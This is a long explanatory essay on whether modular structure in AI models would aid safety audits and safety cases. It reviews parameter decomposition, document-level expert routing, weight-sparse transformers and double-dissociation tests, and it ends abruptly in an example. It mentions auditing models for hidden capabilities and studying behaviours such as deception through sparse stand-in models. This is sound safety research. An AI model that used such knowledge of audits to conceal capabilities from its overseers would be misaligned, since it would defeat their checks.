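# What Modular Structure in Frontier AI Models Would and Would Not Buy for Auditing and Safety Arguments

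## What it means for an AI model to come apart into modules

A system is modular if its parts do most of their work internally and affect one another only a little. Engineers design cars, computers and well-written software this way, which is why a mechanic can test a fuel pump without testing the radio. Nobody designs the inside of a large AI model this way. Developers choose a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers together. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. Whether the finished model divides into modules is therefore an empirical question. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because someone has to judge whether they are safe, and that might be far easier to do piece by piece.

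### How the models compute

Most current AI assistants run on a transformer, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can be tens of thousands long in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, an older model, has 96. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into scores for the possible next tokens, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

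A layer contains two kinds of machinery. Attention heads, many of them side by side, carry information from one token's vector to another's, so that a pronoun late in a sentence can pick up the name it stands for. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately, transforming what is there and often retrieving facts. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream on entering layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part, the stream on leaving the layer is

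$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because each layer follows the formula, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added.

Because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, an analyst can ask what each component contributed. But the components all share that stream, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that any component's output can therefore influence any component downstream, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues noted that two attention heads can avoid interacting, because each typically works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and the two subspaces need not overlap. The architecture does nothing to enforce this separation, though, and the stream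 has limited room. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions of the stream by about a hundred to one.

Many recent models replace the MLP with a mixture of experts. Each layer then holds several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small learned router that scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In the notation of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the layer's output for a token vector $h$ is

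$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}(s(h))} g_i(h)\,E_i(h),$$

where $s(h)$ holds the router's scores, $E_i$ is the $i$-th expert and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it. The point of the design is economy. Mixtral 8x7B, an older model that *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) uses as an example, has eight experts in each such layer and runs two of them per token, so that about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active at a time.

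The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are less modular than their name suggests. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes training the router and the experts together with the rest of the network, and in the standard design nobody assigns an expert a subject. The attention heads and the router stay active whichever experts run, and every expert adds its output to the same residual stream.

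### Parts, audits and safety cases

A component is any part into which an analyst divides a model, such as a layer, an attention head, an expert, a single neuron, or a pattern of activity that some method has picked out, whether or not it works independently. A module is a component that depends little on the rest of the model to work. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the usual structural test, which is that connections are strong within each subsystem and weak between subsystems. Salatiello adds that typical modules specialise, exchange little information and mostly run independently of one another.

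How far a component meets that description depends on its interface, meaning everything through which one component can affect another. In software, the interface may be a short documented list of calls. In a transformer, it includes the whole residual stream, the attention heads that carry information between tokens, and the text that the model writes and later reads back. The bluntest way to find out what a component contributes is ablation, which means switching it off or deleting it and seeing what changes.

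A capability is something the model can do, such as adding numbers or finding a flaw in a program. To measure a capability, researchers commonly define it as a set of queries that exercise it, according to Barez and colleagues. If the set is incomplete, the measurement can miss the capability. For example, a model that fails every English query about synthesising a toxin may still answer in another language.

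An audit systematically examines a model, and often its training records, to establish whether it meets stated requirements. The auditor may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside firm. The findings can be used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Other dangerous industries adopted it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. In the older industries, a safety case can include analyses of both the whole system and single components. That tradition relies on conditions that AI models do not meet, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists as well-specified boundaries,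 stable architectures and known failure modes. Modules with known interfaces would provide some of the missing boundaries, which is much of their appeal to people who write safety cases.

### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

The standard account of why complex things come in parts is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). It describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus put down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it fell to pieces. Hora made stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joined ten of these into a larger one, and made the watch from ten of the larger ones, so when the telephone rang he lost only the subassembly he was working on. Simon supposed a 1% chance of interruption each time a part was added. Tempus would then finish about 44 of every million watches he started, while Hora would finish about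 nine of every ten subassemblies. Simon roughly estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long per watch. The exact expectation is about 2.3 million part-additions per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000.

Simon's next example is closer to an auditor's problem than the watches are, because it is about search rather than building. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so there are $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ combinations, and a burglar working blindly has to try about half of them. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set each dial separately in about 50 tries and open the safe in about 500. The reduction comes entirely from the click. Without it, the division into dials doesn't help, because testing one dial gives no information until the other nine are right.

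Real systems seldom have fully independent parts. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions within its parts are strong and the interactions between them are weak but not negligible. His example is a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values of $r_{ij}$ all fall in square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, one block per room, and every value outside the blocks is at most some small number $\varepsilon$. Within a few hours of a disturbance, each room settles at its own temperature, almost independently of the other rooms. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

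Simon drew two propositions from this. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, its behaviour depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the slow drift in the building's temperature. Both propositions are useful to an auditor, but the second is also a reason for caution, because weak influences between subsystems add up over time. An AI agent that works for hours and keeps reading its own earlier output may run long enough for this to happen.

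Simon also remarked that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and fewer still as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, although he thought the property common in nature and society. He loosened his definition to accommodate economies, where consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors. A residual stream may need the same exception, because every layer reads from it and writes to it.

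### Why AI models might be modular

The main reason for expecting modules in AI comes from evolution. Organisms are highly modular, although simulated evolution usually produces non-modular systems. According to the essay *Evolution of Modularity*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved modular logic circuits by changing the goal every 20 generations, with successive goals combining the same sub-problems in different ways. A fixed goal had produced non-modular circuits. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. Their networks had to detect whether an eight-pixel "retina" showed an object on both its left and right sides. After 25,000 generations, a standard modularity score, which compares the links inside modules with the number expected by chance, was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. When the task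 changed to detecting an object on either side, networks evolved with the penalty adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. AI developers also train on varied tasks that share sub-problems, and they can penalise connections too. Liu and colleagues did so in 2023 and got more modular networks, according to *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Recurrent Computation* (2025). Some researchers hope that similar pressures will make, or could make, AI systems modular. A project that began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp aimed, according to its *Introduction*, to find out what selects for modularity and use it to train agents whose goals sit in a separate part, where people can more easily modify and control them.

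Clune and colleagues wrote that biologists have no agreed explanation of why modularity evolves. The networks they mapped included many entangled ones that performed the task perfectly, so selecting for performance alone does little to prevent entanglement. Sceptics of modularity in AI argue that mixing functions together is often efficient, and that training a whole system at once blurs any existing boundaries between them. The question here is how much modularity would help the people who audit a frontier model and argue for its safety, if the model did have it.

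### What people hope to gain

The first hope is that auditors could check each component separately. A hypothetical model might have 20 components, each with 10 states that matter for safety. Real components vary continuously, so the 10 states are a coarse grouping of what each one can do. Checking every component in each of its states takes $20 \times 10 = 200$ checks. Checking every combination of states takes $10^{20}$, the same as the number of settings on Simon's safe. At one check per second, the first job would take less than four minutes and the second more than three trillion years. If the developer retrained one component and its effects on the others stayed the same, the auditor would have to repeat only 10 checks.

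A second hope is that the safety case for the invented model could consist of 20 smaller arguments, each with its own evidence, and a further argument that the 20 fit together. Specialists could divide the work, and a reviewer who doubted the evidence on component 7 could contest that part without reopening the rest. The savings depend heavily on the argument about fit, and would be very small if making that argument required examining the whole model afresh.

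The third hope is that developers could remove a dangerous capability by removing the module that holds it. Salatiello reports a list of six operations that modular design makes possible in engineering, including excluding, which means taking out a module that the system does not need. Suppose that component 7 of the invented model held everything the model could contribute to designing a dangerous pathogen, and nothing else. Deleting it would end that capability and leave the other 19 components working. This would be a stronger protection than training the model to refuse, since refusal leaves the capability in place for anyone who finds a way around it. Some developers design training methods to produce this arrangement. One such method is gradient routing, which lets chosen data update only chosen parts of the network.

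### Showing that something is absent

All three hopes face a logical problem, even if the components are perfectly clean. A claim that a part does something is easy to support. For example, a few good French translations that fail when the auditor ablates component 3 give considerable support to the claim that it translates French. Safety cases do need some claims of this kind, such as that a filter blocks the requests it is supposed to block, but they mostly need absence claims, meaning claims that nothing in the model does a certain thing. "Nothing in this model can help an amateur make a nerve agent" covers every component and every combination of components, on every possible input. No number of passed tests can prove such a claim, because a single counterexample would refute it. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence" of a capability, and they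 count verifying absence among the tasks that most require examining a model's internal workings.

Modular structure would help here only to the extent that harm is visible in single components. If all 200 checks on the invented model come back clean, they establish that no component is dangerous by itself in any of its 10 states. To conclude that none of the $10^{20}$ joint states is dangerous, the auditor also needs the premise that every dangerous joint state contains at least one component that looks dangerous alone. This premise plays the same role as the click in Simon's safe, which lets the burglar test each dial separately. Without it, the auditor still has to consider pairs, triples and larger groups of components. The auditor is also worse off than the burglar in one respect. The burglar can stop as soon as the safe opens, on average halfway through the search, but an auditor who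 has to show that no combination is dangerous must cover them all.

Even accurate descriptions of all 20 components would not establish what the model cannot do. A component that translates French may also do something else on inputs that nobody tried. The 20 components may not account for everything the model computes. If the auditor deletes component 7 and the model stops answering questions about pathogens, that is evidence of what component 7 did. The auditor would need separate evidence that the other 19 components cannot do the same work together, even after a little retraining.

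## Splitting a trained model, or training a modular one

Checking a model part by part requires dividing it into parts. An auditor can look for a way to divide a finished model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or a developer can train the model to be easier to divide. Outside auditors usually have only the first option, because training is over by the time they see the model. Developers have both, and must decide how much performance or computing time to give up for a model that is easier to divide.

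### Dividing the weights of a finished model

A transformer's neurons, heads and layers are poor units for an audit. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and one computation may run across several heads. A common workaround is to train a transcoder, a wide, simple network that imitates an MLP while using only a few of its own units at a time. Analysts can then study those units instead of the MLP, but the transcoder may reach the same results in a different way.

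*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's own weights instead. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from the company Goodfire and has two predecessors. Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced writing a network's weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. Stochastic parameter decomposition reduced the compute this required. Researchers used both mainly on toy networks, although one group applied the stochastic version to a single layer of GPT-2 small, an old language model.

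VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-one pieces and a leftover:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

A rank-one piece, about the simplest kind of matrix, measures how far the incoming vector points in one direction, $v_c$, and adds that amount of a fixed vector, $u_c$, to the output. A matrix can be split into more of these pieces than it has rows or columns. This matters because networks seem to implement more functions than they have dimensions, a phenomenon researchers call superposition.

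Countless sums of this kind add up to the same matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four demands:

- The pieces must sum to the original weights. The leftover $\Delta$ makes this exact, and training keeps it small.
- The model should need few pieces on any given input. A helper network reads the model's internal activity and gives each piece a score $g_c$ at each token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (it cannot). Training pushes these scores down.
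- Any set of pieces that includes the needed ones must produce nearly the same output as the whole model.
- Each piece should be simple. Even a rank-one piece can hold two unrelated functions that serve different texts, so training penalises one piece that the model needs half the time more heavily than two that it needs a quarter of the time each.

The demand about sets of pieces is much stricter than it looks. Suppose that one piece adds 5 to the score of some word and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so a test that deletes all the supposedly unneeded pieces together would pass them both. Yet deleting either one alone changes the output, and VPD therefore counts both as needed. To enforce the rule, Bushnaq and colleagues run the model with each piece multiplied by

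$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A piece with a score of 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with a score of 0 can take any strength from zero to full. The output should hardly change, whatever the values of $r_c$. Training can't test every value, so it uses some random ones and some that an optimiser picks to change the output as much as possible.

Stochastic parameter decomposition used only random values, which proved too weak a test. When Bushnaq and colleagues left the adversarial search out of training, a later search found values for the "unneeded" pieces that made the reconstruction worse than random. But an unlimited search would be too strict. If a network packs many functions into the same space, each idle one adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. An optimiser could delete only the idle pieces whose noise is negative and let the positive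 noise add up, which would ruin the output without exposing any real mistake in the division. In evaluation, the search must therefore use the same values for a whole batch of texts, so that it can find only systematic flaws.

### What VPD found in a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the test model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. They split its 24 weight matrices into up to 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

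Many of the pieces span several of the model's built-in parts. In the second layer, for example, one pair of pieces directs attention in several heads at once to the tokens just before the current one. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been strong. An auditor who ablated just the head best known for this behaviour would have removed only a fraction of it.

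The invented model's 20 components form 190 pairs to check for interactions, while 10,000 pieces form about 50 million. Bushnaq and colleagues offer a way to group the pieces by merging those that the model tends to need at the same time, whenever merging shortens the overall description. They seldom used the groups because most single pieces already made sense to them. An auditor would need the grouping more than they did, but they did not tune it carefully, and it misses pieces that work together at different positions in a text.

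VPD's advantage over transcoders depended partly on a difference in training goals. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with transcoders and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. For a given number of active parts, VPD did less damage under each of three ways of counting the parts. But Bushnaq and colleagues had trained VPD to preserve the final output and the transcoders to imitate each layer. They report that VPD's lead disappeared when the training goals matched, although VPD did better than transcoders when judged by a goal it wasn't trained for.

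A more important advantage of VPD for an audit is that the number of components in use stayed about the same when Bushnaq and colleagues varied its budget from half to four times the original. Transcoders given a larger budget of units tend to split one broad unit into several narrow ones, so the number of units depends partly on the analyst's settings. An audit plan that lists components needs that number to be stable.

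#### Why small subnetworks can mislead

Interpretability researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a small subnetwork that can produce it with the rest of the model switched off. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt many of these explanations. In their test case, "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". A search without adversarial ablations found six pieces that were enough to predict the word. Some carried the information that a princess is female, and others responded to the verb. With only these six running, the probability rose to 0.895.

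The six pieces could produce the word "her", but its probability fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser chose how strongly to switch the other pieces back on. The six did little to suppress the alternatives that other parts of the model would have predicted. A search that included adversarial ablations kept 150 pieces, which still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under a similar attack.

In a second example, deleting one layer's attention output pieces from the real model cut the probability of a closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers made the same deletion in a subnetwork with everything outside it switched off, the probability stayed near 1. An auditor working from the isolated subnetwork would have concluded that the layer's attention didn't matter. Errors like this are especially serious for absence claims, because those claims depend on correctly identifying which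 parts do nothing.

VPD only partly passes this test. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far adversarial ablations moved the model's predictions, using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions match. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces still matter a great deal, and even the pieces that VPD marks as needed do not fully reproduce the model. The researchers have no settled view of how much robustness is enough. They suggest looking at the ablations that people would realistically perform, which seems sensible for editing a model. Anyone making a safety case would have to say which ablations those are and why others can be ignored.

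#### A hand edit, and the cost

If the pieces are real parts of the model, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced its output vector with one that strongly favours the letter "o", to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. The change worked, with some side effects on other text.

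Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with low-rank adapters, small additions to a weight matrix that are trained on examples. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed the neighbouring tokens less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both counts. The researchers also say they picked a favourable case. The edit is therefore good evidence that the piece affects emoticons, but it does little to show that editing by hand is the best way to change a model.

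Decomposing the model took a lot of computation for its size. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what the model had trained on, but the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list for the helper network imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model has. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of computation, and by that measure training the helper alone took twice as much as training the model. If the ratio were the same for a frontier model, decomposing it would take more computation than training it.

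### Training experts to work in groups

An ordinary mixture of experts seems hard to split by subject, even though it already has separate subnetworks. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) tested this by keeping only the experts that seemed most relevant to each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 15, which left the model barely better than guessing. The router chooses experts separately for each token, so even a text on a single subject uses most of them.

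EMO, their alternative, changes one rule during training: all the tokens in a document must share a pool of experts. Let $p_t$ be the router's probabilities for token $t$ in a document of $T$ tokens. The pool consists of the $d$ experts with the highest average probability,

$$D = \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t,\; d\right),$$

and each token then picks its own experts from $D$. If the pool holds 32 experts and each token uses eight, every token in the document must find its eight among the same 32. Another document can have a different pool. Since a document usually sticks to one subject, experts that serve the same subject come to work together.

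Earlier methods trained separate experts on subjects that people had defined before training, which required data labelled by subject. EMO needs only the boundaries between documents. With gradient routing, as with the earlier methods, the developer chooses which data trains which part of the model.

Two details made the rule workable. Developers normally train a router to spread its work evenly over the experts. Measuring evenness over just a few documents pushes each document towards using many experts, contrary to EMO's purpose. Wang and colleagues measured it over a much larger and more varied batch, so that different documents could balance one another. They also drew a new pool size at random for each document. In smaller trials, models trained with pools of exactly 32 experts did well with 32 and worse with other numbers.

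The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. Each of its expert layers has 128 experts, including one that is always on. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, and trained an ordinary mixture of experts on the same data for comparison. EMO averaged 42.8 on MMLU with all its experts, 41.4 with 25% of them and 39.9 with 12.5%. Those are losses of about 1 and 3 points, compared with 10 and 15 for the ordinary model. A single prompt with a few worked examples was enough to choose a good set of experts for a subject.

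The full model nearly matches the ordinary one, as Wang and colleagues say, but it did slightly worse on four of their five groups of tests. These included a set of nine multiple-choice tests, where it scored 63.1 against 63.9, and school mathematics problems, where it scored 12.0 against 13.9. It scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU. A developer would probably consider this a small loss, at least at this scale.

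The developer gets limited benefits in return. The averages leave out MMLU's miscellaneous category, where small sets of experts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. This is expected if the experts divide by subject, but it means that general abilities don't fit neatly into one group. All the groups also share the attention heads and the always-on expert.

More importantly for an audit, the experiments show that a chosen group of experts can do a job alone, but they don't rule out that the other experts can do it too. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups with risky knowledge as a future use. In another preliminary test, they trained a group of 32 experts separately and then put it back. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the group had alone. The other experts evidently still affected the result, so a developer who replaced one group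 would have reason to retest the whole model.

A developer can make an ordinary mixture of experts more modular without retraining it from scratch. Wang and colleagues took one that had trained on 1 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more with the pool rule. It then scored 42.3 on MMLU with all experts, 38.8 with 25% of them and 35.4 with 12.5%. With about 5% more training, it kept much more of its score than an ordinary model does when experts are removed, though it did less well than a model trained with pools throughout.

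### Training with most weights at zero

EMO leaves the inside of each expert as tangled as before. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to untangle models at the level of single connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a network has few connections, so training has less room to spread one function over many neurons.

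They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string, and for each one searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that still did it well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted text equally well. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string.

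Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and both the full model and dense models of similar ability did make mistakes on long nested lists. Auditors hope for results like this, where understanding the mechanism let researchers predict a failure that the original tests had not revealed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can even be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

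But a small circuit is not necessarily a module. In the more complex tasks, some nodes still served several functions. Gao and colleagues tested each circuit by holding every node outside it at its average activity, and they did not run an adversarial search. The doubts about the princess subnetwork therefore apply here too. They also found that deleting a circuit ruined the model's performance on the task, which shows that the circuit matters but not that everything outside it is irrelevant.

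Sparsity severely limits capability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both, but Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability.

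Better software could reduce this, but part of the problem comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for dense multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way.

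They propose using sparse models as stand-ins instead. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second trial, on predicting colons, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers.

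### Choosing between the routes

| Method | Scale in these experiments | Main cost | Is the audited model the deployed one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 67 million parameters | About twice the computation of training the model, for the helper network alone | Yes, though the division is approximate |
| EMO | 14 billion parameters, 1 billion active | Slightly lower scores on most tests | Yes, if the developer deploys a model trained this way |
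| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a comparable dense model | Only if a very small model is good enough |
| Sparse stand-in with bridges | Four layers | Training a second, inefficient model | No |

On present evidence, training for modularity requires little sacrifice when the developer wants large, rough groups, but severe sacrifices when the developer wants every connection to be readable. Two methods are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense because EMO restricts which experts can work together without restricting the computation inside each expert, while weight sparsity restricts every computation in the network.

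A developer who wants some modularity in a large model would therefore do best to start with something like EMO. The EMO model has about 200 times as many parameters as the one VPD divided and lost little performance, but it is still far smaller and weaker than a frontier model. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether the groups survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant or an agent. If that training made the groups less distinct, an audit of the earlier version would provide little information about the product. It would be safest to keep applying the pool rule until training ends and to measure the groups again before release.

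For an outside auditor with a finished dense model, VPD has a great advantage over a stand-in because its pieces come from the weights that users will actually run. Findings from a stand-in depend on the further claim that the two models work in the same way, which bridges have so far supported only for a few simple behaviours. VPD's disadvantage is the amount of compute it needs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model with respect to a narrow body of text, and Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model on a narrow set of behaviours such as deception. An auditor could decompose a model on biology texts alone with a fraction of the compute, but this would reveal only the pieces that matter on those texts, so it would have the same weakness as an incomplete set of test queries.

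## Testing whether the parts are separate

Any method for dividing a model produces parts, whether or not the model has modules, so an auditor needs to test the parts before relying on them. The most informative test is to delete each part and see which abilities suffer. If the result suggests that the parts are separate, the auditor should rule out other explanations. The auditor should then check that the parts together still behave like the whole model and don't all use the same internal mechanisms. Measuring the connections between parts is easier than these tests, but it reveals the least about how the parts work.

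### Double dissociation

The deletion test comes from the study of brain damage. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a patient who could read every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. Another patient could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Either case alone would be weak evidence of separate machinery, because one kind of word might be more difficult and so suffer first from any damage. Together they form a double dissociation, which is much harder to explain by difficulty alone.

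In an AI model, ablation takes the place of brain damage. Suppose that an auditor of the invented 20-component model suspects that component 3 translates French and component 11 does arithmetic. These invented scores would support both suspicions:

| Invented model | French translation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% |
| Component 3 ablated | 20% | 88% |
| Component 11 ablated | 87% | 25% |

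Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn such a table into a single number, the double dissociation index. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the intended drops, meaning the harm that ablating each part does to its own function. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the collateral drops, meaning the harm that each ablation does to the other function. Then

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\bigl(\min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B),\; 0\bigr).$$

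The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger collateral drop, so one clean ablation can't make up for a messy one. The hypothetical model scores $0.65 - 0.03 = 0.62$. With perfect separation, the score would approach 1.

### How a model without modules can pass

One false pass arises when two ablations damage the same thing by different amounts. Suppose that ablating component 5 lowers French to 80% and arithmetic to 60%, while ablating component 9 lowers French to 20% and arithmetic to 35%. This looks like a double dissociation, because the first ablation hurts arithmetic more than French and the second hurts French more than arithmetic. But both tasks may depend on one shared resource, with arithmetic declining after a small loss of it and French dropping sharply after a larger loss. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. The index avoids this false pass because it is always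 zero when one ablation does at least as much harm as the other to both tasks. Here, ablating component 9 lowers French further than ablating component 5 does, and it also lowers arithmetic by 55 points rather than 30.

Other false passes are harder to catch. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a single small network to form the past tense of English verbs. The intact network got every regular and irregular verb right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of the regular verbs but only 22% of the irregular ones. When they instead hid the regular ending from the network 60% of the time, it learned 38% of the regular verbs and 97% of the irregular ones. These scores would give an index of 0.37, although the network has no separate part for either kind of verb.

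These impairments came before or during learning, whereas an auditor ablates a model that has already been trained. A closer parallel is a network that David Plaut built in 1995, which McClelland and Lupyan also describe. It worked out the meanings of written words using two sets of connections, one running forward and one looping back. Damage to the forward connections mainly hurt its performance on abstract words, while damage to the loops mainly hurt its performance on concrete words. Concrete words benefited more from the loops because they had more features of meaning. The two sets of connections therefore had different roles, but neither was a module for abstract or concrete words.

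Bullinaria thinks the dispute with Plaut is mostly about terminology. In his view, a large enough network that spreads its work over all its neurons will normally show only single dissociations, with irregular items failing first. But he also found a case where general damage produced a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. An auditor should therefore choose tasks that are about equally hard and equally common in the training data, because an apparent split between French and arithmetic could otherwise be a split between common and rare material.

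An auditor who tries many ablations may also find double dissociations by chance. According to *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, the apparent double dissociations in one single-mechanism network were the tails of a bell curve of performance. The invented model has 190 pairs of components, and ten tasks would form 45 pairs, for a total of 8,550 combinations. If one combination in 1,000 looked like a double dissociation by luck, the auditor would find about nine. The auditor should use new questions to retest any pair that stands out, and compare its score with the scores of random ablations that do similar overall damage.

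Scores can be misleading too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated attention heads and whole sublayers of language models, one at a time, to see whether comprehension and production suffered differently. It controlled for severity by measuring how far each ablation shifted the model's predictions, but still withdrew two of its statistics. One had no well-defined scale. The other seemed to show that the two abilities were coupled, but this result came from a term that appeared in both scores.

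### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

A failed test may mean only that the auditor ablated the wrong things. Saha and colleagues distinguish three ways in which functions can be separate. An invented network with two neurons and two functions, which rely on the numbers $a$ and $b$, shows the difference:

- **Separate neurons.** One neuron holds $a$ and the other holds $b$. Switching off a neuron removes one function.
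- **Separate after a rotation.** The neurons hold $a+b$ and $a-b$, so each serves both functions. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each function its own axis.
- **Separate after a linear map.** The neurons hold $a+b$ and $b$. The directions for $a$ and $b$ are not at right angles, so no rotation gives each its own axis, but subtracting the second neuron from the first recovers $a$.

In general, if $h$ is the list of a network's internal activities, the method learns a matrix $Q$ that rearranges them into three blocks,

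$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,].$$

To ablate function A, the researchers set $z_A$ to zero at every time step, convert the result back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue running. They also limit how much more $Q$ can stretch some directions than others, because without this limit $Q$ could magnify a trivial difference until it looked like a part.

Saha and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. The networks had 256 neurons each and had learned 11 tasks borrowed from neuroscience, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used neurons with a smooth, saturating response called tanh, and others used softplus. Earlier researchers had concluded that the tanh networks lacked modular structure.

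| How the researchers divided the network | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even a search for better groups of neurons reached a score of only 0.08. An auditor who ablated neurons would have found no separation, although the two functions did separate along other directions. The scores also depend on how well the search works. In the softplus networks, the search did worse with linear maps than with rotations, which could never happen with a perfect search because every rotation is a linear map.

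The controls suggest that the method finds structure that is already there, rather than using a map flexible enough to split anything. For pairs of tasks that share their main computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, the best index was 0.05 in softplus networks and practically zero in tanh networks. In ten further networks, learned maps averaged 0.26, while random maps that stretched the activity just as much averaged 0.001 and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01.

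If dangerous and harmless uses of biology share most of their computation, an auditor should expect the same failure seen on the overlapping tasks, and no choice of axes will separate the dangerous uses from the harmless ones.

The additional networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Guessing would be right half the time.

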